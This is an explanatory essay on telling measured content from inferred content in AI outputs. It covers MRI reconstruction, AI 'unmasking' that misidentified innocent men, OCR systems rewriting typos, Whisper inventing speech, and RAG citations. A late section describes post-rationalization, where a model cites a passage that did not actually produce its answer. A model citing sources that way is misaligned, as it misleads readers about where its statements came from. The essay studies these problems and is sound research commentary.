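The smudged scan contained some evidence of the typo, but in other cases the source contains no evidence about part of the output, and we can identify that part exactly using mathematics.

Suppose a camera measures only the combined brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and the total is 10. The pixels could be (5, 5) or (9, 1). The difference between them, (4, −4), adds up to zero, so adding any multiple of it to an image doesn't change what the camera measures. Mathematicians call the set of all such changes the null space of the measurement.

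The image (9, 1) is therefore the sum of (5, 5), which the measurement fixes, and (4, −4), which it doesn't. If software returns (9, 1), the (4, −4) came from the software's assumptions about what pixels look like. If a perturbation test replaces the scene with one whose true values are (1, 9), the total is still 10. The software gets the same input, so neither it nor any improved version can respond to the change.

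Prior knowledge can sometimes legitimately supply what the source leaves undetermined. If the left pixel is always nine times as bright as the right one, a total of 10 does establish (9, 1), much as Dretske's chess player could work out where the knight was. But a network's expectations about faces or brains hold only most of the time, so they can't establish the missing details in the same way.

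Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, apply this split to medical scans. An MRI scanner doesn't take a photograph. It measures how strongly various coarse and fine patterns are present in the body, and software calculates an image from them. Measuring fewer patterns makes the scan faster, but then the missing ones belong to the null space. In symbols,

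g = Hθ + n

where θ is the object, H describes what the scanner does to it, g is the data and n is noise. The null space contains every θ for which Hθ = 0, and any object splits in exactly one way into a measured part and a null part:

θ = θ_meas + θ_null

With real equipment, the border is less sharp than in the two-pixel example. Some patterns affect the data so faintly that noise swamps them. Bhadra and colleagues include these patterns in a "generalized" null space, which requires choosing a cutoff for how faint is too faint.

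They then define "hallucination maps", which show where a reconstruction has gone wrong because of its prior. For the measured part, the map compares the reconstruction with what the data yield without any prior, so nobody needs to know what the object really looked like. For the null part, the map has to compare the reconstruction with the object itself. Researchers can do this in a simulation, where they know the true object, but not with a hospital scan.

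In one simulation, the scanner measured a third of the patterns. A neural network trained on 2,500 images of adult brains and two methods that used no training images each filled in the rest. On new adult brains, the network produced visibly fewer hallucinations than the other methods. On brain scans from a dataset of children with epilepsy, made on different machines, it lost that advantage and put false structures into the image. The scanner left the same share of patterns unmeasured in both groups, but the network's prior suited the adults but not the children. This is worrying because doctors scan people to find what is unusual about them.

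More recent work tries to draw useful conclusions without knowing the true object. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that when software wrongly transfers a detail into an image, the detail must be almost invisible to the measurements. They also prove that software will invent some small details if its images fit the data and it settles on a narrow enough range of answers. However, one can calculate an upper limit on the size of these inventions from the set of realistic images that fit the data. In the two-pixel example, if brightness can't be negative, the left pixel must lie between 0 and 10, so a reconstruction that matches the total can't be wrong by more than 10 there. This limit isn't much help, but a better camera would lower it.

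Iagaru and colleagues also cite a clinical study of an accelerated MRI method, in which image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases while new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. A prior is only one of several causes of artefacts, but the figures suggest that doctors may learn little from how good an image looks about which parts of it the scanner measured.

### The unmasked agent

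On 7 January 2026, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in witnesses' videos. Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR in *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* that users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" him, and that a picture of a bare-faced man was soon circulating with a name. It is unclear where the name came from, but people turned their anger on at least two men with that name who had no connection to the shooting. One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The other owned a gun shop in Missouri and, according to Tuquero (2026) in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, somewhat resembled the man in the pictures. He told the fact-checkers that he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal.

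The mask put the lower half of the agent's face in the null space, so the video would have been the same whatever his jaw looked like. Some versions of the picture showed him smiling, though the footage never showed his mouth. Hany Farid, who specialises in analysing digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that enhanced pictures can be clear and yet "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification". The clarity was probably part of the problem. The picture combined the uniform from the video with a jaw from Grok, and nothing in it marked which parts came from which source.

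Blur creates a less obvious version of the same problem, because it removes fine detail everywhere instead of hiding one area. Later that month, a US senator displayed an AI-sharpened frame from a video of another Minneapolis shooting, that of Alex Pretti. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* found that much of the general shape of the scene matched the blurry original. The sharp details did not, and one agent had no head. Some people who saw the picture claimed that Pretti was holding a weapon, but AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) explains that verified footage showed a phone.

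Running the same enhancement several times can expose some invented details. If the man smiles in one version and not in another, the smile didn't come from the video. Agreement between versions is much weaker evidence that a detail did, because all the versions come from the same prior. Iagaru and colleagues warn that methods that measure uncertainty this way may assign high confidence to a hallucination.

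### Why dependence is not enough

An output can depend heavily on its source and still be wrong. In the Greek books they studied, Karamolegkou and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote a Latin letter in place of a Greek one that looks like it. These mistakes had median image gains between 4.1 and 5.7, depending on the model, compared with 0.45 to 1.12 for correctly transcribed text. The wrong letters depended more on the image than the correct text did, partly because most correct text is easy to predict. Similarly, in the simulated MRI scans, one false structure appeared in the images from all three methods. Bhadra and colleagues traced it to noise in the data, so it isn't a hallucination under their definition.

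Low gain is somewhat useful as a warning sign that an answer is wrong. When Shin compared wrong answers with right ones on questions about objects in pictures, the wrong answer had the lower gain in roughly 80% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Gain can therefore help someone decide which answers to check first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the checking.

A different objection is that an output can depend entirely on its source and still be an inference. Suppose a lender's software turns a person's payment history into a credit score of 580. The same history always produces the same score, and adding a missed payment lowers it, so the score would pass any perturbation test. But, as with the software that rates voices for warmth, nobody can tell from the source alone whether 580 is right. Lenders also use the score to predict whether the person will make future payments. If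 the lender published its formula, anyone could check the arithmetic, as they can with the total on a receipt. "This formula gives 580 for this history" would then be a record, but "this person will probably default" would still be an inference.

A record therefore has to be checkable as well as dependent on its source. Checkability alone isn't enough, because a model that always writes "problem" passes the check wherever "problem" is correct. Parts of an output can be checked separately. Someone with the Minneapolis video could compare the uniform in Grok's picture with the footage, but would have nothing to compare the jaw with.

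## Transcribing text and speech

A transcript can be hard to classify as recording or inference, even though anyone who can read can check it against the page, because the check does not show whether its words depend on the page. This can differ between two programs that read the same page, and even between two words in one program's output.

### From ink to letters

Early OCR programs cut a line of print into separate characters and compared each one with stored shapes. Most current programs of the older type don't separate the characters. A neural network moves along an image of one line and, at each narrow slice, gives a probability to every character in its alphabet and to a blank, which means "no character here". The program then merges repeats and removes the blanks, which leaves a string of characters. The length of the line limits the length of the string, and the string can contain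 only characters from the alphabet.

A vision-language model has no such link between slices and letters. One part of it turns patches of the image into lists of numbers. A language model then transcribes the page one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on those numbers and on everything the model has written so far. The words "the ambulance took her to the" make "hospital" much more likely to come next, whatever the ink looks like. The model can also keep writing past the end of the page.

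Older systems seem to have some language prior, although Lee and colleagues hold that they have essentially none. Tesseract, a long-established open-source program, comes with word lists that it can use to choose between possible readings. Even without a list, a network trained on lines of real text can use neighbouring letters to help identify a doubtful one, because "th" is far more common in those lines than "tq". When Karamolegkou and colleagues jumbled the letters of Greek and Arabic texts as thoroughly as their method allowed, the character error rates of Tesseract and Kraken, another older-style program, rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) replaced English text with random strings of letters, and the accuracy of the older-style PaddleOCR-v5 fell from 94.4% to 89.5%. These losses don't measure the prior exactly,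 but they give no reason to think it is zero.

But the difference in degree is large. On the jumbled Greek and Arabic, the vision-language models' error rates rose by 10.6 to 42.5 points.

### The copier that swapped digits

In 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, scanned a building plan on a Xerox office machine. In the scan, three rooms of different sizes were each labelled 14.13 square metres, although only one had that label on the paper plan.

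To save space, the Xerox machine's compression software cut the page into small patches, stored one patch from each group that looked nearly alike, and pasted it wherever the others had been. It did not use character recognition. Because the software accepted matches that were too loose, a 6 could turn into a sharp 8. Xerox later released a software fix.

No learned model was involved in the scan, so it would count as a record under the mechanism criterion. But it fails the test of dependence, because it showed the area of one room as 14.13 when the paper had 21.11. The software did rely on an expectation about content, namely that a patch resembling an earlier patch is the same symbol. Unlike a language model, it had no tendency to choose plausible numbers. That probably helped Kriesel notice the error, since a visibly larger room was labelled with the same area as a small one.

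### Rewriting what is legible

Lee and colleagues built their test from 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They changed about 5% of the characters on each page by scrambling the letters inside words, swapping letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord" for "standard") or putting in random letters. They left out scrambling for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Then they ran 15 systems on the original and altered pages.

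In English, the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words on the page) rose by up to 6.9 points for general-purpose vision-language models. It rose by 0.1 to 3.4 points for vision-language models specialised in OCR, and by less than 0.8 points for older OCR. Lee and colleagues report the same ordering in all three languages, but their figures for the other two fit it less closely. With random letters in Korean, Tesseract had the largest increase of all 14 systems tested, 3.6 points, and it already got 40% of the words wrong on clean pages.

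The table gives results for seven systems on English pages with scrambled words. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| System | Words wrong on clean pages | Unaltered words wrong on scrambled pages | Scrambled words wrong | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (older OCR) | 0.40% | 0.57% | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| docTR (older OCR) | 0.57% | 0.68% | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
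| Gemini-3-Flash (general) | 0.35% | 0.41% | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (general) | 0.35% | 2.18% | 3.00% | 27% | about 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general) | 0.40% | 2.93% | 3.95% | 31% | about 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialised) | 0.42% | 3.76% | 4.81% | 59% | about 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B (general) | 1.34% | 7.89% | 10.40% | 46% | about 4.8% |

The 59% for olmOCR-2-7B is a share of its errors on altered words, since the percentages for the different types of error add up to 100, though Lee and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of all altered words. The model copied more than 95% of the scrambled words correctly and restored fewer than 3%. InternVL3.5-4B restored more of them, although restorations made up a smaller share of its errors.

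The increase in errors on unaltered words is more surprising. Qwen3-VL-4B got 7.3 times as many of these words wrong as on clean pages, the largest increase for a general-purpose model, and the figures for olmOCR-2-7B imply a factor of about nine. Because scrambled words made up only about 7% of each page, roughly 90% of Qwen3-VL-4B's errors were on unaltered words. Restored spellings account for only about 3% of its errors. Lee and colleagues suspect that the same mechanism causes both problems, because models that restored more words also tended to make more mistakes elsewhere. They may be right, but their count includes missing words, so one skipped line would count as a dozen errors. Whatever the cause, a few typos can make the rest of a page less reliable. Results on clean pages don't predict this effect, since Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini-3-Flash were equally accurate on clean text but not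 on altered pages.

Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what it was, to find out where in the model rewriting happens. They compared the model's internal activity for each altered word with its activity for the original. The two were almost identical up to layer 12 of the model's 36 and then diverged, most for random letters and least for scrambled ones. The model restored only 20 scrambled words, and 19 of them were in the quarter of cases where the activity had diverged least by the last layer. In several layers the model gave the altered word more weight than the original, so rewriting doesn't seem to come from ignoring the word.

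This finding explains less than it seems to, because the last layer comes just before the model starts its answer. A model about to write "problem" will probably be in a similar state there whichever spelling is on the page, so the similar activity may be a result of the model's choice of word rather than its cause.

The model also did better on shorter words, restoring 18 of the 208 scrambled words with four to six letters, 2 of the 63 with seven and none of the 138 longer ones. Scrambling a long word changes it more, so less remains for the model to recognise. Lee and colleagues describe a sharp cutoff at eight letters. The trend looks real, but the exact cutoff is uncertain because the model restored only 20 words.

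### Does a better language model rewrite more?

Lee and colleagues argue that stronger language priors produce more rewriting. Gemini-3-Flash is hard to fit into that account. It is a general-purpose Google model that presumably has at least as good a grasp of English spelling as the small open models in the test. Yet it restored none of the scrambled words, and its word error rate rose by at most 0.23 points, about as little as for older OCR. (These error rates cover the 456 of 500 English documents that it processed successfully in every version.)

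The odds calculation offers a possible explanation. Gemini-3-Flash may assign "problem" as high a prior probability as the other models do and still copy "prbolem", because it gets more information from the letters. Nobody has measured its prior, so this is a guess. Size alone doesn't explain the difference either. When Lee and colleagues compared different sizes of two Qwen model families, the two-billion-parameter versions handled altered text best in both, and larger versions did not get steadily better or worse.

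Small models may have to trade some performance on visual tasks, such as reading documents, for better language ability. In *LINGUDISTILL*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) restored much of the language ability that a 460-million-parameter model had lost while learning to handle images. The restored model averaged 0.557 on reading documents and other visual tasks, compared with 0.592 for a version that had the same training without the restoration. Those tasks mostly involve answering questions, so the scores are weak evidence of how well either version copies typos. Gemini-3-Flash shows that a capable language model can transcribe text without rewriting it, but not how Google achieved this.

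### Similar scores, different errors

Most OCR tests report an error rate, the share of characters or words that a system gets wrong. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that error rates on scans of real books did not separate vision-language models from older programs. In Ancient Greek, Kraken, an older program, and LightOnOCR-1B, a vision-language model, both had a median character error rate of 4.1%. In Arabic, the most accurate of the seven systems, Kraken (3.1%), and the least accurate, Tesseract (24.6%), were both older programs. Kraken had been trained on similar books, while Tesseract had been trained mainly on modern or computer-made print.

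The programs' errors also differed. Kraken copied 53% of the Greek lines perfectly and LightOnOCR-1B only 27%, despite their equal scores. In Arabic, 45% of the vision-language models' wrong words were real words, compared with 22% for Kraken and 34% for Tesseract. A spelling checker looks for strings of letters that aren't words, so it wouldn't flag these errors. The vision-language models also occasionally repeated a word over and over or wrote Latin letters in the middle of an Arabic line, which the older programs never did.

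Image gain, which measures how much the image raised a word's probability, suggests that real but wrong words aren't always guesses. In Greek, the wrong words from olmOCR-2-7B had lower gains than its errors in accents and similar marks, so the model's expectations probably played a large part in the wrong words. Wrong words from Qwen3-VL-8B had higher gains than its errors in marks, which means the image had pushed the model towards the wrong word. Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference. In Arabic, wrong words had the lower gain in all three models. Two models can therefore make the same kind of mistake for different reasons, and someone who has only the transcript can't tell.

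This may be why remedies work unevenly. Karamolegkou and colleagues gave the image's contribution extra weight as the model wrote, a method similar to the one Shin tested on questions about pictures. This lowered the character error rates of the two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised them by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic.

DeepSeek-OCR makes the role of the prior unusually easy to see, because its designers wanted to compress a page into as few image tokens as possible. Liang and colleagues tested it on ordinary English pages and pages of random letters. At the setting with the fewest image tokens, its accuracy was 88% on English and 20% on random letters. At a setting with more image tokens, it rose to 98% and 62%. Fewer image tokens presumably provide weaker evidence, so the model relies more on its prior. When given scrambled words, the model correctly turned "ayreadl"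 into "already", but it turned "eepetadr" into "expected" when the original was "repeated".

Liang and colleagues conclude that priors artificially inflate the system's accuracy by 60–80% under compression. This overstates the case, because random letters contain more information than English does. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter, whereas a random choice among 52 capital and small letters carries 5.7 bits. Any system that can keep only a little information about a page will do worse on random letters. The 20% accuracy is a good reason not to use that setting for serial numbers, but it doesn't mean the system read only a fifth of the ordinary text.

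Lee and colleagues asked systems to find ten-character product codes, which are similar to serial numbers, in 150 real documents. Vision-language models that worked directly from the pages had a median score of 69%. When OCR software transcribed the pages first and a language model then picked out the codes, the median was 94%. That language model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much more capable than most of the models that worked directly from the pages, so some of the gap may come from its skill at picking out the codes rather than from more accurate transcription.

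*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages scanned from microfilm in an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Investigators use the archive to identify victims and reconstruct state violence. The vision-language model Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median character error rate, 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for docTR, the best of the older programs. Qwen's mean error rate was higher, at 11.2%, because it failed badly on some pages.

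Those failures affect the score, but others barely change it. Gardella and colleagues also found vision-language models adding people to lists of names, and replacing one person or country with another on mostly legible pages. Changing a six-letter surname on a page of 3,000 characters adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the character error rate. Fifty misread accents would add more, but would matter much less to a family looking for a relative. Older OCR also gets names wrong, but the result is usually visibly garbled. The study describes examples without counting them, so it doesn't show how common such substitutions are.

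### Words that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers can have the same problem. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, writes a transcript token by token, much as a vision-language model writes out a page. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used it in 2023 to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed the recordings twice, a few weeks apart, and looked for places where the two transcripts differed and had more words than the speaker had said. After checking by hand, they found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%.

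Whisper's transcripts sometimes include sentences that nobody said. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first transcript continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." A second transcript of the same recording mentioned an egg wash instead. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they introduced things like violence, false names or illnesses. Invented text was more common in recordings with long silences, which put people with aphasia at a disadvantage.

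This method can't find inventions that come out the same both times, and later work suggests that many do. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (*HALAS*, 2026) had people mark invented words in seven systems' transcripts of company earnings calls. On average, a system's ten most common inventions, such as "okay" and "thank you", made up 55% of the total. The 2023 figure may therefore be too low, although Koenecke and colleagues used different recordings.

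Recently reported rates of invented text vary widely with the audio. On standard test recordings, *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports invented text in between 0.003% and 1.8% of samples, depending on the system and type of speech. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found low rates on recordings from the European Parliament, but rates of up to 20% on noisier telephone calls. Barański and colleagues found invented text in between 21% and 44% of clips from the earnings calls, but they had chosen clips on which the systems disagreed. Whisper large-v3 invented text in 858 of these clips, so its rate across the whole collection of 57,390 was at least about 1.5%, which gives a minimum for ordinary use.

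Speech recognisers' hallucination rates are highest on recordings in which nobody speaks, where the correct transcript is empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examined how Whisper responds to such sounds, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of them. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 86.9% for the same version on another set of sounds. A hallucination rate therefore means little without a description of the recordings used to measure it.

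All these studies count transcription errors, but Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined correctly transcribed words in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*. They replaced the sound of a single word with silence, kept the rest of the sentence, and measured how far the word's probability fell. Depending on the system, 33% to 49% of correctly transcribed words kept at least about half their probability. They then ranked the correct words and phrases by how much their own sound had contributed. With that sound removed, the systems still wrote 76–83% of those in the lowest fifth, but only about 1% of those in the highest fifth.

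The share of a system's correct words that depended little on their own sound had no clear relation to its accuracy. Granite Speech 4.1 made the fewest errors of the six systems but had the second-highest share, 44%.

These results don't show that the systems guessed a third or more of their correct words. As with image gain, when the figure is low, the system may also have heard the word clearly. Because silence only removes evidence, it doesn't show what happens when the sound contradicts the context, such as when a witness says "can't" after a sentence that leads everyone to expect "can". To find that out, researchers would have to substitute the sound of a different word, as Lee and colleagues substituted different letters on the page.

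### Leaving a gap

Scholars who publish ancient inscriptions and papyri separate what they read from what they supplied, using conventions that date from a 1931 meeting in Leiden. They put restored letters in square brackets and a dot under any doubtful letter. These provenance labels let other scholars reject a restoration without doubting the rest of the line.

Asking a model to mark illegible text instead of guessing doesn't reliably work. Gardella and colleagues told the models they could prompt freely not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where the page couldn't be read. On one patch with no recoverable text, most of the vision-language models whose output they show still wrote plausible words. The words differed from model to model, which suggests they didn't come from the page.

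Instructions help somewhat more with legible text. When Lee and colleagues told two models to copy typos exactly, the extra errors on altered pages fell by roughly 30–50%. But the error rate of one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, rose from 0.29% to 0.66% on clean pages.

Changing the model itself has worked better, at least for speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) describes a recogniser of whispered speech trained to account for uncertainty in the signal. The recogniser wrote text for 4.5% of noise-only recordings, compared with 25–36% for four other systems. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activity while it ran, which cut the share of non-speech sounds for which it wrote text from 86.9% to 27.3% but slightly reduced its accuracy on real speech.

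Whether a gap is better than a guess depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a gap costs the reader one minute, because they have to look at the page, and a wrong word that nobody notices costs c minutes. If the guess is right with probability p, guessing is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × c < 1

For the smudged word in the earlier example, the guess "problem" was right 50 times out of 51. If the office worker loses ten minutes to a wrong word, each guess wastes 0.2 minutes on average, so the software should guess. If a lawyer loses ten hours, each guess wastes almost 12 minutes, and the software should leave a gap. This calculation requires a reliable value of p, but a model's own estimate depends partly on its prior, so it may be much too confident about pages unlike the ones the model was trained on.

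### The case for correcting

Inference from context can also recover words that would otherwise be lost. On the typical page of the Uruguayan archive, docTR got about 25% of words wrong and Qwen 3.6 about 5%, so someone searching for an ordinary word would miss it roughly one time in four with docTR and one time in twenty with Qwen 3.6. The archive has more than three million pages, so nobody can make up for failed searches by reading it all. If the researcher opens the scanned page after each hit, an invented word wastes a minute, but a page that the search misses may never be found. This seems to me a strong argument for using the vision-language model for search, though a weaker one when searching for names, which are harder to predict from context.

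Some speakers want transcripts to correct their speech. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish "verbatim" transcripts from "clean" ones. A speaker with aphasia might say "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball". A clean transcript could reduce this to "He wanted to, they were having a ball". Mei and colleagues regard several versions between these two as equally defensible, and they argue that developers should ask people with aphasia which they prefer. A speech therapist, however, may need a transcript that keeps every false start.

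A clean transcript can still be a record if it follows a stated rule, such as leaving out fillers, word fragments and repetitions. In practice the rule is often unclear. In the transcripts that Mei and colleagues collected in October 2023, Amazon's service kept fillers and most of the others removed them. Whisper removed repeated words only some of the time, so a reader who finds no repetition in its transcript can't tell whether the speaker was fluent.

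Correction can also be a separate step. Karamolegkou and colleagues had a language model correct finished transcripts without seeing the pages. This significantly improved the output of four of the seven systems in Greek but made six of the seven worse in Arabic, so it is not a safe default. However, when correction comes after copying, an archive can keep both versions, so that an office worker can search for "problem" and a historian can still see that the page has "prbolem".

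## Retrieving and quoting documents

Someone who searches the Uruguayan archive gets a list of scanned pages and has to read them. Many AI systems now do the reading too. They search a collection of documents, give a language model the passages they find, and return a written answer with quotations and citations. If the documents are already digital, every quotation can be exact. But unlike a transcript, which is supposed to cover the whole page, the answer contains only what the system selected.

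Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares it to answering with the book open. If someone asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, an ordinary language model has to rely on what it retained from training, while a RAG system can look up the case and copy the date.

### Exact quotations, wrong answer

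Suppose a customer asks a railway company's chatbot, "Can I get a refund if I cancel the ticket I bought in the January sale?" The answer is in the company's rule book.

The system has already split the rule book into passages. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) cut Wikipedia articles into 100-token chunks and put the article's title at the start of each. Splitting copies the text exactly, but the developer chooses where to cut. In the rule book, the cut separates the refund rule from its heading, "Section 3".

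Next, a trained model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The system keeps the original text, so this step loses no words, but nobody can check a vector except by running the model again. The system turns the question into a vector too, and ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction:

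similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

q · p means multiplying the matching numbers in q and p and adding the results, and |q| is the length of q. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the question's vector is (4, 3) and the first passage's is (3, 4), the passage scores (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
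|---|---|---|
| "A passenger who cancels a ticket before departure receives a full refund." | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| "The company pays refunds within 14 days of cancellation." | (5, 0) | 0.80 |
| "Section 3 does not apply to promotional fares." | (0, 5) | 0.60 |

The system then keeps only the k most similar passages. Wallat and colleagues kept five. If the railway's system keeps two, the language model does not receive the exception. It answers yes, quotes both remaining sentences exactly and cites the right passage for each. The correct answer is no, because a sale ticket is a promotional fare.

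A customer who looks up the two quotations will find them in the rule book. The "yes" is the model's own conclusion, which is reasonable given the passages the model had but wrong given the whole rule book. Everything below the cut-off is in the null space for the model that writes the answer, so the company could delete the exception, the sentence that matters most, and the chatbot's answer would stay the same.

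Keeping three passages would include the exception, but the model would still have to work out that the refund rule belongs to Section 3, because splitting the document removed that heading. In a large collection, a higher k also adds passages that only look relevant, and Magesh and colleagues note that these can make answers worse.

### Ranking as judgement

A search for every passage that contains the word "promotional" uses exact matching. The documents determine the result, and anyone could repeat the search by hand, so the list of hits is a record. Many systems, including the one that Wallat and colleagues tested, also use a keyword formula called BM25, which gives a passage more points for sharing rare words with the question. The formula is public, so the scores are records too, like a credit score with a published formula. The claim that the top-scoring passages are the most relevant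 is still an inference. If the scores come from learned vectors, people can't check them without the model.

Extraction means copying a stretch of text out of a passage. The copied words are a record, but the model uses judgement to choose where the stretch begins and ends. In free writing, the model chooses the words as well.

Exact matching can also miss relevant passages. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, on the unemployment insurance laws of all 50 US states. To save computing time, STARA first discarded provisions that didn't match certain word patterns, which sometimes removed relevant ones with unusual wording. But anyone can read the patterns and work out what wording they would miss, which nobody can do with a similarity ranking.

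Similarity is an especially poor guide in law, where a passage may use all the right words but apply only in another state or before a certain date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) repeats an example from Magesh and colleagues. When they asked the research tool Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept with a similar name.

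The ranking method can affect answers a great deal, even when the same model writes them. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, paired GPT-5 with two ways of finding passages and asked it about the EU's data protection law. At least one claim was unsupported or contradicted in 20% of its answers with BM25 and 36% with learned vectors. But for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, answering questions about a national civil code, the rate was lower with learned vectors (32%) than with BM25 (46%).

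### Copying inside a model

See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, made perhaps the clearest attempt to separate copying from writing inside a model. Their system summarised news articles one word at a time. At each step it calculated p_gen, the probability of generating a word from its vocabulary rather than copying one from the article. The probability of a word w was

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × Σ aᵢ

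P_vocab(w) is the probability of w when the model writes from its vocabulary. The attention weights aᵢ measure how much the model focuses on each word of the article, and they add up to 1. The sum covers every place in the article where w appears.

One article reported that Nigeria's new president was confident of being able to "thwart criminals". An earlier type of model, which could not copy, wrote "destabilize nigeria's economy" instead. This is much like writing "problem" for "prbolem", since "thwart" is a rare word. The formula makes such a substitution less likely. Suppose that p_gen is 0.17, that P_vocab is 0.001 for "thwart" and 0.2 for "destabilize", and that half the attention is on "thwart" in the article, which doesn't contain "destabilize". Then

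P(thwart) = 0.17 × 0.001 + 0.83 × 0.5 ≈ 0.415

P(destabilize) = 0.17 × 0.2 + 0.83 × 0 = 0.034

The model copies "thwart", although its vocabulary distribution gave "destabilize" 200 times the probability of "thwart". The other numbers are invented, but p_gen did average 0.17 when See and colleagues tested the system, so copying had 83% of the weight on average.

The attention weights that decide which words the system copies also come from training, which limits how well a figure like that could serve as a provenance label. In the same article, the president planned to fight corruption throughout the country and, separately, to curb violence in the north-east. One version of the system wrote that he planned to "aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". It could have copied every one of those words from the article, but the claim does not appear there. See and colleagues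 nevertheless describe this summary as accurate.

They also found that p_gen was highest at the beginnings of sentences, at the joins between copied fragments, and at full stops that cut a copied sentence short. At these points the system decides what to combine and what to leave out. If it copies a sentence up to the word "except" and generates a full stop there, that one character can reverse the sentence's meaning.

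Most current language models have no explicit switch between copying and generating, so researchers look for copying in their attention heads, components that, for each new token, give different weights to the tokens before it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes how Wu and colleagues identified "retrieval heads". They hid a short passage in a long text and asked a question that the passage answered. As the model wrote each token of the answer, they checked whether a head gave the most weight to the same token in the hidden passage. The head's score was the share of the answer's tokens for which it did. According to *DySCO* (2026), retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of all attention heads.

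These heads seem to be a real mechanism for copying, but they don't cleanly separate recording from inference. The score misses heads that help a model paraphrase, and heads that score well on one kind of material may not do so on another. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) argues that the set of retrieval heads changes as the model writes. A head may also focus on a word the model would have written anyway, and the same problem makes a low image gain hard to interpret.

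### Whether the cited passage produced the answer

A citation in a RAG answer is a kind of provenance label, because it attributes a statement to a particular passage. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also helped cause the model to make the statement. This is a stricter sense of "faithful" than the one people use for summaries.

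Suppose a model writes that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a passage that confirms it. The model may have read this in the passage, or it may have known the answer from training and then looked for a passage that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The text and the citation are identical either way. Some systems post-rationalize by design, writing the whole answer first and then searching for sources to attach.

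To test for it, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model the company Cohere trained for RAG, answer questions with citations. They took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was chosen at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

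These percentages need a comparison, because the model might have cited some of the doctored passages without the extra words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model and added that comparison. For passages the model had already cited elsewhere, it cited 79–90% of the doctored versions somewhere in its answer, compared with 100% of the same passages before they were doctored. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the right sentence, planting the words made a difference of 11 to 20 percentage points.

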